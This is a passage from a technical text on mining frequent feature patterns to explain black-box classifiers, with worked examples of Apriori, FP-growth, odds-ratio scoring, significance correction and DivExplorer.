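Mining such a large space is feasible because adding an item to a pattern never increases its support. Each item is another condition, so the records that contain the larger pattern are a subset of those that contain the smaller one. In the example, 300 people smoke, 120 of them have high blood pressure, and 40 of those exercise. If a pattern is too rare, every pattern that includes it is also too rare, so an algorithm can skip those larger patterns without counting them.

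Predicted risk lacks this property because it can rise or fall as items are added. The average risk is 0.36 among smokers, 0.6 among smokers with high blood pressure, and 0.4 among those who also exercise. An algorithm that dropped a pattern for its unremarkable risk might miss an important combination that contains it. This is the practical reason for searching by support first and looking at risk afterwards.

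Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, built the Apriori algorithm on this property. It works through the patterns by size:

1. Count every single item and discard those below the minimum support.
2. Join pairs of surviving patterns that differ only in their last item, to form candidates that are one item longer.
3. Prune every candidate that has a discarded pattern inside it.
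4. Count the remaining candidates in one pass over the data, discard the rare ones, and return to step 2 until no candidates are left.

In an example from the paper, the frequent patterns of size three are {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {1,3,5} and {2,3,4}. Joining these produces {1,2,3,4} and {1,3,4,5}. Apriori prunes the second because {1,4,5} is not frequent, which leaves one candidate to count. Earlier algorithms extended patterns while reading the data, and would have counted five candidates for a single record containing items 1 to 5.

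The running example has the items S, H and E and a minimum support of 10%, or 100 records. The single items appear in 300, 320 and 480 records, so all three are frequent. The pairs are also frequent, with 120 records for {S, H}, 130 for {S, E} and 140 for {H, E}. The join step combines them into {S, H, E}, which the pruning step keeps because all its pairs are frequent. Apriori then counts 40 records containing {S, H, E} and discards it.

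The protective effect of exercise is also lost. For a smoker with high blood pressure who exercises, the remaining list includes {S, H}, which has an average risk of 0.6, but no pattern that explains why this person's risk is only 0.4. Adding absence items doesn't help at this threshold. The pattern {S, H, $\bar{E}$}, which describes the high-risk group exactly, has only 80 records, so the search would miss it too.

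A minimum support of 4% would keep everything here, but on real data a low threshold produces very long lists. *Closed sets, generators, condensed representations* (2002), a set of lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, reports 5,771 frequent patterns in a census dataset at a minimum support of 20%, 26,307 at 10%, and 90,755 at 5%. Borgelt points out in *Frequent item set mining* (2012) that the output can easily be larger than the data.

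### FP-growth

Apriori is inefficient mainly because it reads the data once for every pattern size and has to create candidates before it can reject them. Han, Pei and Yin, in *Mining Frequent Patterns without Candidate Generation*, calculate that 10,000 frequent items lead to more than 10 million candidate pairs. A single frequent pattern of 100 items would require about $10^{30}$ candidates, because Apriori has to generate all its subsets first.

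Their algorithm, FP-growth, reads the data only twice. The first reading counts the items. The second writes each record into a tree, with its frequent items in order from the most to the least common, so that records with the same beginning share a branch. For the running example the order is E, H, S, and the 1,000 records become seven nodes:

- E: 480
  - H: 140
    - S: 40
  - S: 90
- H: 180
  - S: 80
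- S: 90

The number at each node is the number of records whose path goes through it. Mining starts from the rarest item:

1. Find every node for S and read off what lies above it: E and H in 40 records, E alone in 90, H alone in 80, and nothing in 90.
2. Count the items in these paths. E appears with S in 130 records and H in 120, which gives the frequent pairs {S, E} and {S, H}.
3. Repeat the process inside {S, H}. The only item above it is E, with 40 records, so this branch ends.
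4. Move on to H. The paths above it contain E in 140 records, which gives {H, E}. Nothing lies above E, so the search is over.

FP-growth gives the same result as Apriori, without the triple. It still loses combinations that fall below the minimum support, but its speed makes lower thresholds practical. Han and colleagues found it about ten times as fast as Apriori. On a dataset of 67,557 positions from the game Connect-4, the tree at 50% support needed 13,449 nodes to store 2.2 million item occurrences. Short records share fewer beginnings and compress less well, and a large dataset may produce a tree that doesn't fit in memory.

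Borgelt considers Apriori mainly of historical interest, because depth-first methods such as FP-growth are faster and use less memory. Apriori remains common in work on explanations, including that of Massi and colleagues, perhaps because it is simple and the datasets are often small.

### Closed patterns

Many frequent patterns match the same records. Suppose the example had a fourth item, T, for "takes blood-pressure tablets", that held for exactly the 320 people with high blood pressure. The patterns {S, H}, {S, T} and {S, H, T} would then all match the same 120 people. At 10% minimum support, the list would double from 6 patterns to 12 without adding any information.

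Pasquier, Bastide and colleagues (1999), in *Discovering frequent closed itemsets for association rules*, proposed keeping only the largest pattern for each group of records. Such a pattern is called closed, meaning that adding any other item would lose at least one record. The closed version of a pattern contains every item shared by all the records that contain the pattern. For {S, H}, this is {S, H, T}. The example with tablets has six closed patterns at 10% support, the same as the number of frequent patterns before T was added.

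This step loses no information, because the support of any frequent pattern equals the highest support among the closed patterns that include it. A pattern and its closed version cover the same people, so they have the same average predicted risk and the same value on any score that compares these people with the rest. A stricter option is to keep only maximal patterns, the frequent patterns that become infrequent if any item is added. Without T, these would be the three pairs, and the exact supports of the single items would be lost.

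A-Close, by Pasquier and colleagues, works through patterns in order of size, like Apriori, but drops any pattern that has the same support as one of its parts. It computes the closed versions of the remaining patterns at the end. It clearly outperformed Apriori on strongly correlated data such as a census and did about equally well on weakly correlated data. In the Helsinki figures, 10,513 of the 90,755 frequent patterns at 5% support are closed. CLOSET, by Pei, Han and Mao, finds closed patterns with an FP-tree. *CFIRE* also mines closed patterns, so that it does not have to limit the number of features in a pattern.

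Closed patterns can include items that the classifier doesn't use. The classifier in the example ignores tablets, yet every closed pattern with high blood pressure also includes them. One could report the smallest versions instead, which Borgelt calls generators, but these include both {S, H} and {S, T}. The records don't show which of the two the classifier uses, so finding out requires a query that changes one item and leaves the other alone.

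### Mining within one class

Massi and colleagues mine only the rarer class. This makes it easier for that class's patterns to pass the threshold, because a support of 10% then means 10% of the class. In the running example, this is 8 of the 80 high-risk people instead of 100 of the 1,000 records. The table gives the support of some patterns in each group.

| Pattern | All 1,000 records | 80 high-risk | 920 not high-risk |
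|---|---|---|---|
| {S, H} | 12% | 100% | 4.3% |
| {S, E} | 13% | 0% | 14.1% |
| {H, E} | 14% | 0% | 15.2% |
| {S, H, E} | 4% | 0% | 4.3% |
| {S, H, $\bar{E}$} | 8% | 100% | 0% |

Within the high-risk class, {S, H} is easy to find. But every pattern that contains exercise has a support of zero, because exercise keeps all these smokers below the high-risk threshold. Mining this class alone therefore can't find {S, H, E}, however low the minimum support is set.

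Any search limited to the high-risk class can miss protective patterns. By definition, these patterns are less common in that class than outside it, and the search finds them only if they still reach the minimum support there. The more protective a combination is, the more likely it is to fall below that threshold.

The general remedy is to mine the other class too or to include items for absence. In the example, mining the 920 others finds {S, H, E} only with a threshold of 4.3% or less, since a 10% threshold would again return the two pairs that have no effect of their own. With an absence item, the high-risk class yields {S, H, $\bar{E}$} at full support. This pattern describes the high-risk people exactly, but it isn't in the record of the smoker who exercises, so it explains that person's lower risk only indirectly. Both remedies also require counts in both classes. {S, H} and {S, H,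 $\bar{E}$} have the same support among high-risk people, so we have to count the 40 others who have {S, H} to see that {S, H, $\bar{E}$} is more precise.

Massi and colleagues tested one-class mining on ten simulated datasets of 10,000 records, with roughly a quarter in the rarer class. For each method, they built a predictive model from ten patterns. Mining both classes at the same 10% threshold performed almost as well overall but missed more members of the rarer class, and a 50% threshold worsened the results on every measure. The test is good evidence for one-class mining when the aim is to recognise a rare class. It provides little evidence about finding protective patterns, because in the one trial whose patterns they plot, nine of the ten selected patterns raised the odds of the rarer class and one lowered them.

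### Random intersection trees

Instead of building patterns up from single items, one can start from whole records and remove items. Random intersection trees, the method of Shah and Meinshausen, do this with records from one class:

1. Draw a random record from the class and take all its items.
2. Draw another record from the class and keep only the items that both share.
3. Continue for a set number of draws. Whatever remains is a candidate pattern.
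4. Repeat the whole process many times, and keep the candidates that are rare in the other class.

The draws form a tree, with several continuations from each partial result, so the algorithm doesn't repeat the early steps. It can also abandon a branch as soon as the remaining pattern is too common in the other class, because removing more items cannot make it less common. The candidates are always closed patterns within the class, since an intersection of records contains everything those records share.

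The method works because irrelevant items disappear faster than a common pattern does. Suppose half of the records in a class contain a certain pattern of four items, and each of 1,000 irrelevant items appears independently in 20% of them. Five random records all contain the pattern with probability $0.5^5$, or about 3%. When they do, they also share only 0.3 irrelevant items on average. About 95 attempts give a 95% chance of retaining the pattern at least once, compared with about 41 billion possible sets of four among 1,000 items. The number of attempts depends on how common the pattern is, not on its size.

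Shah and Meinshausen describe a case in which Apriori has no advantage over trying every pair. Two features always agree in one class and are independent in the other, while each feature by itself is equally common in both classes. Apriori can't discard any single item, so its running time grows with the square of the number of features $p$. Random intersection trees need only slightly more than linear time. In general, their running time grows as $p^\kappa$, where $\kappa$ can be close to 1 for very sparse data, compared with $p^s$ for trying all patterns of size $s$. They are no faster than trying every pair if the two features occur together only as often as they would by chance if they were independent.

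The algorithm needs no minimum support, but rare patterns are still hard to find. {S, H, E} holds for 1 in 23 of the people who are not high-risk. Two random draws from that class both contain it once in 529 attempts, and three draws all contain it once in 12,167. Choosing the high-risk class would be useless, for the same reason as before. The version of the algorithm in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions* (Basu, Kumbier and colleagues, 2017) leaves the choice of class open, so an analyst can run it once for each.

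The method also requires binary features and classes. *The xyz algorithm for fast interaction search in high-dimensional data* (2016) notes that it is unclear how to generalise the method to continuous data, so continuous features still need cut points. Like Apriori, the method finds patterns associated with a class, whether or not their effects are additive.

### Querying the model for a few interactions

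A different approach ignores the frequencies in the data and queries the black box about combinations directly. It does not matter that {S, H, E} has only 40 records, because eight queries reveal its effect of −0.3 even if only one person in the dataset has all three features. However, $n$ features have $2^n$ masks, which is too many to query when $n$ is large, so these methods assume that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few features.

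SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, writes the model's output as a Fourier transform. If $K$ is the set of features that a mask keeps,

$$v(K) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|K \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Each set of features $T$ has one coefficient $F(T)$, which enters with a plus or a minus depending on whether the mask keeps an even or an odd number of the features in $T$. SPEX finds the large coefficients in four steps:

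1. It queries the model with masks arranged so that the many coefficients add up into a small number of sums.
2. Because most coefficients are close to zero, some of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
3. It repeats the queries with certain features switched in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched features, so the sequence of sign changes identifies the set.
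4. It uses the coefficients found so far to clean up the other sums, and continues until no new ones appear.

The third step uses an error-correcting code from telecommunications, designed to recover a message from noisy signals. With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, 1,000 features need roughly 38,000 queries. Those features form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, so fitting a term for each one is infeasible. The older interaction methods that Kang and colleagues compared with SPEX work only up to about 20 features. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the outputs of language models up to 20% better than methods that give each feature one number.

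Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise than the Harsanyi dividends of the previous section, although the running example needs only five nonzero dividends and all eight Fourier coefficients are nonzero. The three-way dividend adds and subtracts eight outputs, so if each output is off by 0.02, the dividend can be off by 0.16. A Fourier coefficient is an average of outputs with changed signs, so its error cannot exceed 0.02. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on dividends failed in practice because of this sensitivity to noise. Once the large Fourier coefficients are known, they are easy to convert into products of zero-one variables, the same form as an interaction term. *ProxySPEX* (2025) does this and uses the products to search for the set of features that gives the highest output.

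SPEX has to start again for every instance. Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2024), in *SHAP zero Explains Genomic Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, do most of the computation once. The models they explain take DNA sequences, where each position holds one of four letters. SHAP zero queries the model on sequences from the whole space of possible inputs and builds a sketch from the model's $s$ largest Fourier coefficients, which takes on the order of $sn^2$ queries for sequences of length $n$. It then uses the sketch to calculate Shapley values and interactions for any later sequence without querying the model again.

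SHAP zero saves more time per prediction when there are more predictions to explain, because its initial computation is spread over them. Tsui and colleagues explained predictions for 1,038 sequences of 26 letters from TIGER, a model of how well guide RNAs bind. Including the initial computation, SHAP zero averaged 6.5 seconds per sequence. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values by sampling, took 109 seconds, so SHAP zero took less total time from about 61 sequences on. For interactions of up to three features, a sampling method called SHAP-IQ took two hours per sequence. For inDelphi, a model of DNA repair, there were only 134 sequences, each of 40 letters. SHAP zero averaged 40 minutes per sequence, compared with 55 minutes for KernelSHAP and 37 hours for SHAP-IQ.

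However, the sketch is an approximation. On 10,000 test sequences, it reached an $R^2$ of 0.82 for inDelphi but only 0.55 for TIGER, so the explanations left out almost half of the variation in TIGER's output. SHAP zero's Shapley values still correlated at 0.83 with KernelSHAP's. The comparison for interactions is more limited because SHAP-IQ was so slow that Tsui and colleagues ran it on only eight sequences for TIGER and four for inDelphi. Neither SPEX nor SHAP zero would suit a model that depends on many small interactions or on combinations of more than about five features.

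SHAP zero also treats all letters as equally likely at every position. Patients' features are not spread evenly, and the same assumption would give the 40 smokers with high blood pressure who exercise as much weight as the 250 people with none of the three features. This would raise the average prediction in the running example, which is the base value for every explanation, from 0.198 to 0.2625.

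## Scoring a pattern as risk or protection

Mining returns patterns and their supports, but a pattern's support doesn't show whether the people who have it get high or low predictions. To call a pattern risky or protective, one has to compare those people's predictions with another group's.

### Six scores from one table

The comparison starts with a two-by-two table that divides people by whether they have the pattern and whether they are high-risk. The classifier in the running example gives each person a probability, which can be used as a fractional count. Someone with a predicted risk of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the high-risk column and 0.3 to the other. For {S, H}, the 80 people who do not exercise add 56 to the high-risk column and the 40 who exercise add 16, for a total of 72.

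| | High-risk | Not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With {S, H} | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Without {S, H} | 126 | 754 | 880 |
| Total | 198 | 802 | 1,000 |

The two cells in the first row are $a$ and $b$, those in the second are $c$ and $d$, and the total is $n$. Six common scores are calculated from these numbers.

| Score | Formula | Value for {S, H} | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | $a/(a+b)$ | 0.60 | Average predicted risk of people with the pattern |
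| Lift | confidence divided by $(a+c)/n$ | 3.03 | How many times the dataset's average risk this is |
| Leverage | $a/n - (a+b)(a+c)/n^2$ | 0.048 | High-risk people with the pattern beyond the number expected by chance, as a share of the dataset |
| Relative risk | $a/(a+b)$ divided by $c/(c+d)$ | 4.19 | How many times the risk of people without the pattern |
| Odds ratio | $ad/(bc)$ | 8.98 | The same comparison, in odds |
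| Difference in mean prediction | $a/(a+b) - c/(c+d)$ | 0.46 | How much higher the average prediction is than for people without the pattern |

Confidence is the only one of the six that involves no comparison, so it is easy to misread. The classifier labels 220 of the 300 smokers as not high-risk, which gives the rule "smokers are not high-risk" a confidence of 73%. But the share in the whole dataset is 92%, so smokers are labelled high-risk more often than average. Searches that rely on confidence can return huge numbers of such rules. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) cites the benchmark dataset Covtype, for which the top 197,183,686 rules found by minimum support and confidence are all negative associations of this kind.

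Lift and leverage both compare a pattern's risk with the dataset average, but leverage multiplies the difference by the pattern's support, so it also depends on how common the pattern is. Smoking by itself has an average risk of only 0.36, yet its leverage of 0.049 is slightly above that of {S, H}, because smoking covers 300 people and {S, H} covers 120. Leverage is therefore more useful for finding patterns that matter to many people than for explaining one person's prediction.

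Relative risk is easier to put into words than the odds ratio. People with {S, H} have about four times the predicted risk of everyone else. Reading the odds ratio of 8.98 as "nine times as likely" would more than double the true figure. The two measures nearly agree only when the target class is rare in both groups.

The odds ratio has two technical advantages. If one counts people who are not high-risk instead, it simply turns into its reciprocal, 1/8.98. Relative risk does not: people with {S, H} have 4.19 times the chance of being high-risk, while everyone else has 2.14 times their chance of not being high-risk. Massi and colleagues use this symmetry to rank risk and protective patterns in one list, so that an odds ratio of 0.25 counts as much as one of 4. (They print the ranking quantity as $\log|OR|$, but only $|\log OR|$ has this effect.)

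The other advantage is that the odds ratio does not change when an analyst duplicates all the records in one class, a common way to balance a dataset. Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki (2010) give an example in which multiplying one column of a small table by 2 and the table's rows by 3 and 4 lowers the confidence from 86% to 75% but leaves the odds ratio at 12.

### Outcomes, labels and probabilities

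The "high-risk" column can be based on true outcomes, the model's labels or the model's probabilities. Only the last two describe the model, because a score from true outcomes would be the same for every classifier trained on the data, even one that didn't use blood pressure.

Visualisation tools can blur this difference. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) studies a model that predicts from a patient's medications whether an emergency department will admit them. For each patient, the workflow looks for a small set of medications whose removal would change the prediction, then groups patients who share the same set. One view shows 2,201 patients, of whom the hospital admitted 624. It admitted 136 of the 185 patients in the group for vancomycin, an antibiotic, and 13 of the 231 in the ibuprofen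 group. Compared with all other patients, the odds ratios for admission are about 8.7 and 0.13. The groups come from the model, but the odds ratios describe what the hospital did. Measuring how strongly the model associates vancomycin with admission would require counting predicted admissions instead.

The model's labels carry less information than its probabilities. In the running example, high blood pressure raises a non-smoker's predicted risk from 0.1 to 0.2. The label is "not high-risk" in both cases, so a score based on labels does not reflect the change. Labels are the right choice if the label itself needs explaining, for example because a clinic treats everyone above the threshold. For most other purposes, probabilities are better if the black box provides them.

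### The choice of comparison group

The protective combination {S, H, E} covers 40 people, each with a predicted risk of 0.4. As fractional counts, that is 16 high-risk and 24 not high-risk. The table compares these 40 people with five different groups.

| Comparison group | People | Average risk | Odds ratio for {S, H, E} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 960 | 0.19 | 2.85 |
| Smokers with high blood pressure who do not exercise | 80 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
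| Smokers without high blood pressure who exercise | 90 | 0.2 | 2.67 |
| Non-smokers with high blood pressure who exercise | 100 | 0.2 | 2.67 |
| People with none of the three items | 250 | 0.1 | 6.00 |

{S, H, E} is a risk pattern compared with everyone else, but a protective one compared with smokers with high blood pressure who do not exercise, with about a quarter of their odds. The 40 people with this pattern have a higher predicted risk than most of the dataset because they smoke and have high blood pressure, but a lower one than they would have without exercise. A pattern can therefore be called "risk" or "protective" only relative to a named comparison group.

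The natural way to show what one item contributes to a pattern is to compare people who match the whole pattern with people who match all of it except that item. Most software instead compares the first group with everyone else, which is a poor choice for this purpose. Leaving out each item in turn gives a three-item pattern three odds ratios, as in the second, third and fourth rows, which show that exercise is the item that lowers the risk. These comparison groups are smaller, though, and in a dataset with few smokers there may be hardly anyone in them.

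The odds ratio also depends on whether a group is compared with all patients or only with those outside it. Krause and colleagues describe their odds ratio as a comparison with the full set of patients, but their formula uses only the patients outside the group. For {S, H}, the odds ratio is 6.08 against the full set and 8.98 against the rest. The first is lower because the full set includes the 120 people with the pattern, whose high risk raises its odds.

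The value of 6.08 can also be calculated as a ratio of supports. In *Identifying Candidate Risk Factors for Prescription Drug Side Effects*, Reps, Guo and colleagues (2016) looked for patterns in the medical records of patients who had kidney failure after taking aminosalicylates, drugs for inflammatory bowel disease. They divided each pattern's support among these patients by its support among patients who took the drugs but did not have kidney failure. The pair of furosemide (a diuretic) and co-proxamol (a painkiller) appeared in 6.74% of the first group and 1.38% of the second, a ratio of 4.89. This support ratio always equals the odds of the outcome among people with the pattern divided by the odds in the whole dataset.

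The ratio alone can mislead, since a pattern may be more common among patients with kidney failure only because they are older. Reps and colleagues therefore drew five people without kidney failure for every case, matched the age and gender distributions, and included age and gender in the regression that tested each pattern. *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* (2015) builds a similar adjustment into the mining. Its algorithm, FastCMH, tests whether a pattern is associated with the class among people who share the same value of another variable, such as an age group. The same confounding arises when one scores patterns against a model's predictions.

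### Odds ratios and interaction effects

The odds ratio for a combination includes the separate effects of its items, so it can be large even when the items don't interact. In the earlier example, two conditions each triple the odds, and their interaction effect in log-odds is zero. People with both conditions still have nine times the odds of people with neither, which is close to the 8.98 for {S, H}.

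Dividing a pair's odds ratio by the odds ratios of its two conditions isolates their interaction. Among people in the running example who do not exercise, smoking alone has an odds ratio of 2.25 against people with neither condition, and so does high blood pressure alone. Without an interaction, the two together would have an odds ratio of $2.25 \times 2.25 = 5.06$. The actual odds ratio is 21, so the interaction multiplies the odds by another 4.15. The logarithm of this factor is the pair's Harsanyi dividend on the log-odds scale.

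Patterns without an interaction term of their own can also look risky. Compared with everyone else, people with {S, E} have an odds ratio of 1.52 and people with {H, E} have one of 1.49, because both groups include the 40 people who have all three items, along with others who smoke or have high blood pressure.

Genetic studies have the same difficulty. In *Genotype Pattern Mining for Pairs of Interacting Variants Underlying Digenic Traits*, Okazaki, Horpaopan and colleagues use FP-growth to find pairs of genotypes that are more common in people with a disease than in people without it. Among 96 people with the eye disease macular degeneration and 50 without it, they found 132 pairs that passed their thresholds. Seventy of these included the same variant, already linked to the disease by itself. Okazaki and colleagues say that they test for differences in frequency and do not aim to detect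 interactions. In another dataset, on opioid dependence, they used a separate calculation to test their only significant pair for an interaction. The interaction had a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.31 and 0.02 for the two variants alone.

### Empty cells

The table often has an empty cell, since a classifier may never give a certain label to people with a pattern. In the running example, the only high-risk people are the 80 smokers with high blood pressure who do not exercise. Nobody without {S, H} is high-risk, so the odds ratio of {S, H} has a zero in its denominator and is treated as infinite. The odds ratio of {S, H, E} is zero, because nobody with that pattern is high-risk.

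The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four cells before calculating the score. The table shows how this changes the scores of several patterns, comparing the people who match each pattern with everyone else.

| Pattern | Odds ratio from probabilities | Odds ratio from labels | From labels, with 0.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| {S, H, $\bar{E}$} | 12.8 | infinite | 296,401 |
| {S, H} | 8.98 | infinite | 3,500 |
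| {S, H, E} | 2.85 | 0 | 0.14 |
| {S, E} | 1.52 | 0 | 0.038 |
| {H, E} | 1.49 | 0 | 0.035 |

The correction makes the values finite, so one can sort them. Their direction is reliable, but their size means little because it depends mostly on an arbitrary constant and on the number of records. For example, adding 1 to each cell instead of 0.5 would cut the value for {S, H} from about 3,500 to about 1,740.

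The number of records also distorts the ranking at the protective end. Of the last three patterns, only {S, H, E} has a joint term in the formula for exercise and the other items, but it gets the weakest protective score because it covers only 40 people. The other two cover 130 and 140 people, none of them labeled high-risk. All three patterns switch from risk to protection when they are scored by labels instead of probabilities. Their average predicted risks are above the dataset's average but mostly far below the threshold, so they all count as zero when converted to labels.

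Empty cells also occur in real data. In the opioid data, 14 of 143 dependent patients had the significant genotype pair and none of the 153 healthy controls did. Adding 0.5 to each cell changes the odds ratio from infinite to about 34.

Fractional counts avoid the problem unless the model outputs probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A random forest can output these values when all its trees agree, so an analyst may need the correction even with fractional counts.

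### Confidence intervals

An odds ratio from a few records can be far from the value in a larger sample. Krause and colleagues draw a 95% confidence interval around each one, using the standard formula

$$\exp\left(\log OR \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{d}}\right)$$

The smallest cell has the most influence on the interval's width. For {S, H}, the fractional counts give an interval from 6.0 to 13.5. With labels and the 0.5 correction, the interval runs from about 210 to 57,000, and almost all of its width comes from the one cell that contains only the added 0.5. The interval for the opioid pair runs from 2 to 580.

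If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no association. However, an analyst cannot use the interval to decide which comparison group is right. For {S, H, E}, the interval runs from 1.5 to 5.5 against everyone else, and from 0.13 to 0.63 against smokers with high blood pressure who do not exercise. The pattern is therefore a statistically significant risk pattern in the first comparison and a statistically significant protective pattern in the second.

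The formula was made for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient fell ill, and predicted probabilities vary less. For example, all 40 people with {S, H, E} have a predicted risk of exactly 0.4. Intervals from fractional counts are therefore rough and tend to be too wide.

### The number of patterns tested

At a 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 patterns will look significant even if none is related to the class. Mining makes this much worse because the search may cover millions of patterns and the analyst looks only at those with the highest scores.

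Most methods for this problem control the family-wise error rate, the probability of reporting even one false pattern. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of patterns tested. Twenty yes-or-no features with absence items give 3.5 billion patterns, so each would need a p-value below about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$. *Redesigning pattern mining algorithms for supercomputers* (2015) calls detecting a significant pattern under such a correction "hopeless".

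The solution comes from the statistician Robert Tarone, who noticed that some patterns are too rare ever to be significant. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) explains why. Counts are whole numbers, so each pattern has a smallest possible p-value, reached when all or none of its records belong to the target class. With 80 high-risk people among 1,000, a pattern found in one record can't have a p-value below 0.08, even if that person is high-risk. Two records can reach 0.006, four records 0.00004 and five records 0.000003. Patterns that can't reach the significance threshold can't become false discoveries, so the correction doesn't need to count them.

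The threshold and the number of testable patterns depend on each other. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) gives the rule

$$\sigma_{\text{Tarone}} = \max\{\sigma : \sigma \cdot |\kappa(\sigma)| \le \alpha\}$$

where $\alpha$ is the overall significance level and $\kappa(\sigma)$ is the set of patterns that could reach a p-value of $\sigma$ or less. Suppose a search covers a million patterns, but only 1,500 of them occur in five or more records. The threshold is then $0.05/1500$, or about 0.00003. Patterns with four records cannot reach it, so it was right to leave them out. A plain Bonferroni correction would have required 0.00000005.

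LAMP, a method by Terada and colleagues, combines this idea with frequent-pattern mining in three steps:

1. It finds the minimum support below which no pattern can be significant.
2. It counts the closed patterns at or above that support, and divides the significance level by this number. Patterns that cover the same people have the same p-value, so they need only one test between them.
3. It reports the closed patterns that pass.

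LAMP thereby gives minimum support a statistical justification, whereas analysts usually pick the threshold by hand.

Protective patterns are also at a disadvantage here, because a group with no members of a rare class is not very surprising. None of the 40 people with {S, H, E} has a high-risk label, but 40 people drawn at random from the dataset would include no high-risk person about 3% of the time. That result is barely significant for one test and not significant after correcting for many. To reach the threshold of 0.00003 from the example above, a protective pattern would need about 117 records with no high-risk person, while a risk pattern needs only five records, all high-risk. Fractional counts do not easily solve this, since these tests require whole numbers.

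Even with Tarone's improvement, the Bonferroni correction counts each pattern's risk of a false alarm separately, although patterns such as {S, H} and {S, H, $\bar{E}$} share most of their records. Permutation tests account for this overlap. The analyst shuffles the class labels among the records many times, repeats the search, and notes the best p-value in each shuffled dataset. A pattern counts as significant only if its p-value in the original data is lower than nearly all of these. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) makes such a search practical without a limit on pattern size. Okazaki and colleagues used permutations to obtain a corrected p-value of 0.022 for the opioid pair. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (Hanhijärvi, Puolamäki and Garriga, 2009) proposes a correction that treats each frequent pattern as one hypothesis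 and works with any mining algorithm.

When a model supplies the labels, the only uncertainty comes from which people ended up in the dataset. A significant pattern would probably also be associated with high or low predictions in a new sample of similar people. Significance does not show whether the model responds to the pattern itself, and testing that requires querying the model.

### Dividing a pattern's score among its items

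Once a pattern has a score, a reader may want to know which of its items are responsible for it. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis developed DivExplorer for this purpose in *Looking for Trouble*. It calculates a pattern's divergence, which is the rate of some yes-or-no result among people with the pattern minus the rate in the whole dataset. The result can be the true class, the predicted class or a type of error. DivExplorer counts it during mining, so the scores add little to the running time.

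DivExplorer uses Shapley values to divide a pattern's divergence among its items. The calculation requires the divergence of every smaller pattern contained in the original. These smaller patterns are at least as frequent as the original, so a miner that finds the original also finds all of them.

The same calculation works with mean predictions in place of yes-or-no results. In the running example, {S, H} has an average risk of 0.6, which is 0.402 above the dataset's 0.198. Smoking contributes 0.206 of this difference and high blood pressure 0.196. For {S, H, E}, the divergence is 0.202, and the shares are +0.16 for smoking, +0.15 for high blood pressure and −0.11 for exercise. Exercise lowers the pattern's average risk, although it is still above the dataset's. These values resemble SHAP values but describe groups of real records instead of one instance.

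Pastor and colleagues apply DivExplorer to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among 6,172 defendants, COMPAS wrongly classified 8.8% of those who did not reoffend as high-risk. For African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, the rate was 30.8%. The number of prior offences contributed most to the difference, followed by race, and being male added little.

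DivExplorer calls items such as exercise in {S, H, E} corrective, meaning that they bring a pattern's rate closer to the dataset average. For example, COMPAS's false-positive rate was 15.0% among African-American men but 9.7% among those with no prior offences, so having no prior offences is a corrective item for that pattern.

An item can be corrective without being protective, since it can also correct a rate that is too low. Defendants with short jail stays and no prior offences had a false-positive rate 4.4 percentage points below average. Among the African-American defendants in this group, the rate was 0.3 points below average. Race is the corrective item here, and it raises the false-positive rate. Conversely, an item that moves a pattern from 5 points above average to 10 points below is protective but not corrective, because it leaves the pattern further from the average.

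Pastor and colleagues score all frequent patterns, partly to find corrective items. An older tool, Slice Finder, stops extending a pattern once the model performs badly enough on it. A search that stopped at {S, H} because its risk was already high would miss the effect of exercise.

A weakness of Shapley values is that an item's contribution shrinks when the pattern also includes an item that overlaps with it. The earlier item T stands for tablets that exactly the people with high blood pressure (H) take. Adding T to {S, H} lowers the contribution of H from 0.196 to 0.091, and T also gets 0.091. The DivExplorer paper says that each of two such items gets half of its original contribution. *Pattern-based algorithms for Explainable AI* (Pastor, 2021) changes this to "only part", which is more accurate. DivExplorer can hide the longer pattern by dropping any pattern where removing an item barely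 changes the divergence.

Another measure, global divergence, averages an item's effect over all the frequent patterns it could join. Pastor and colleagues tested it on artificial data with ten random yes-or-no features, where a classifier made errors only if the first three features were all equal. When scored alone, each of these three appeared harmless, and random noise gave unrelated features larger scores. Global divergence correctly identified the three. But it gives one value per item, so it doesn't show which combinations cause the errors.

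DivExplorer also reports a t-value for each pattern. It first adds one to both the yes count and the no count, so a group of 40 people with no high-risk labels gets a rate of 1 in 42 instead of zero. The correction for African-American men without prior offences has a t-value of 2.8, which chance alone would produce about once in 200 tests. The t-value does not account for the number of patterns tested. If the search covered 100 patterns, a Bonferroni correction would require a result that chance produces only once in 2,000 tests.

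### Filtering Alzheimer's patterns by relative risk

One can also use the score to guide the mining itself, instead of scoring patterns afterward. *Temporal Pattern Mining for Analysis of Longitudinal Clinical Data* (Spooner, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) does this to find early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Its main dataset covers 1,037 Australians aged 70 to 90, who were examined up to seven times, two years apart. During the study, 146 of them were diagnosed with possible or probable Alzheimer's.

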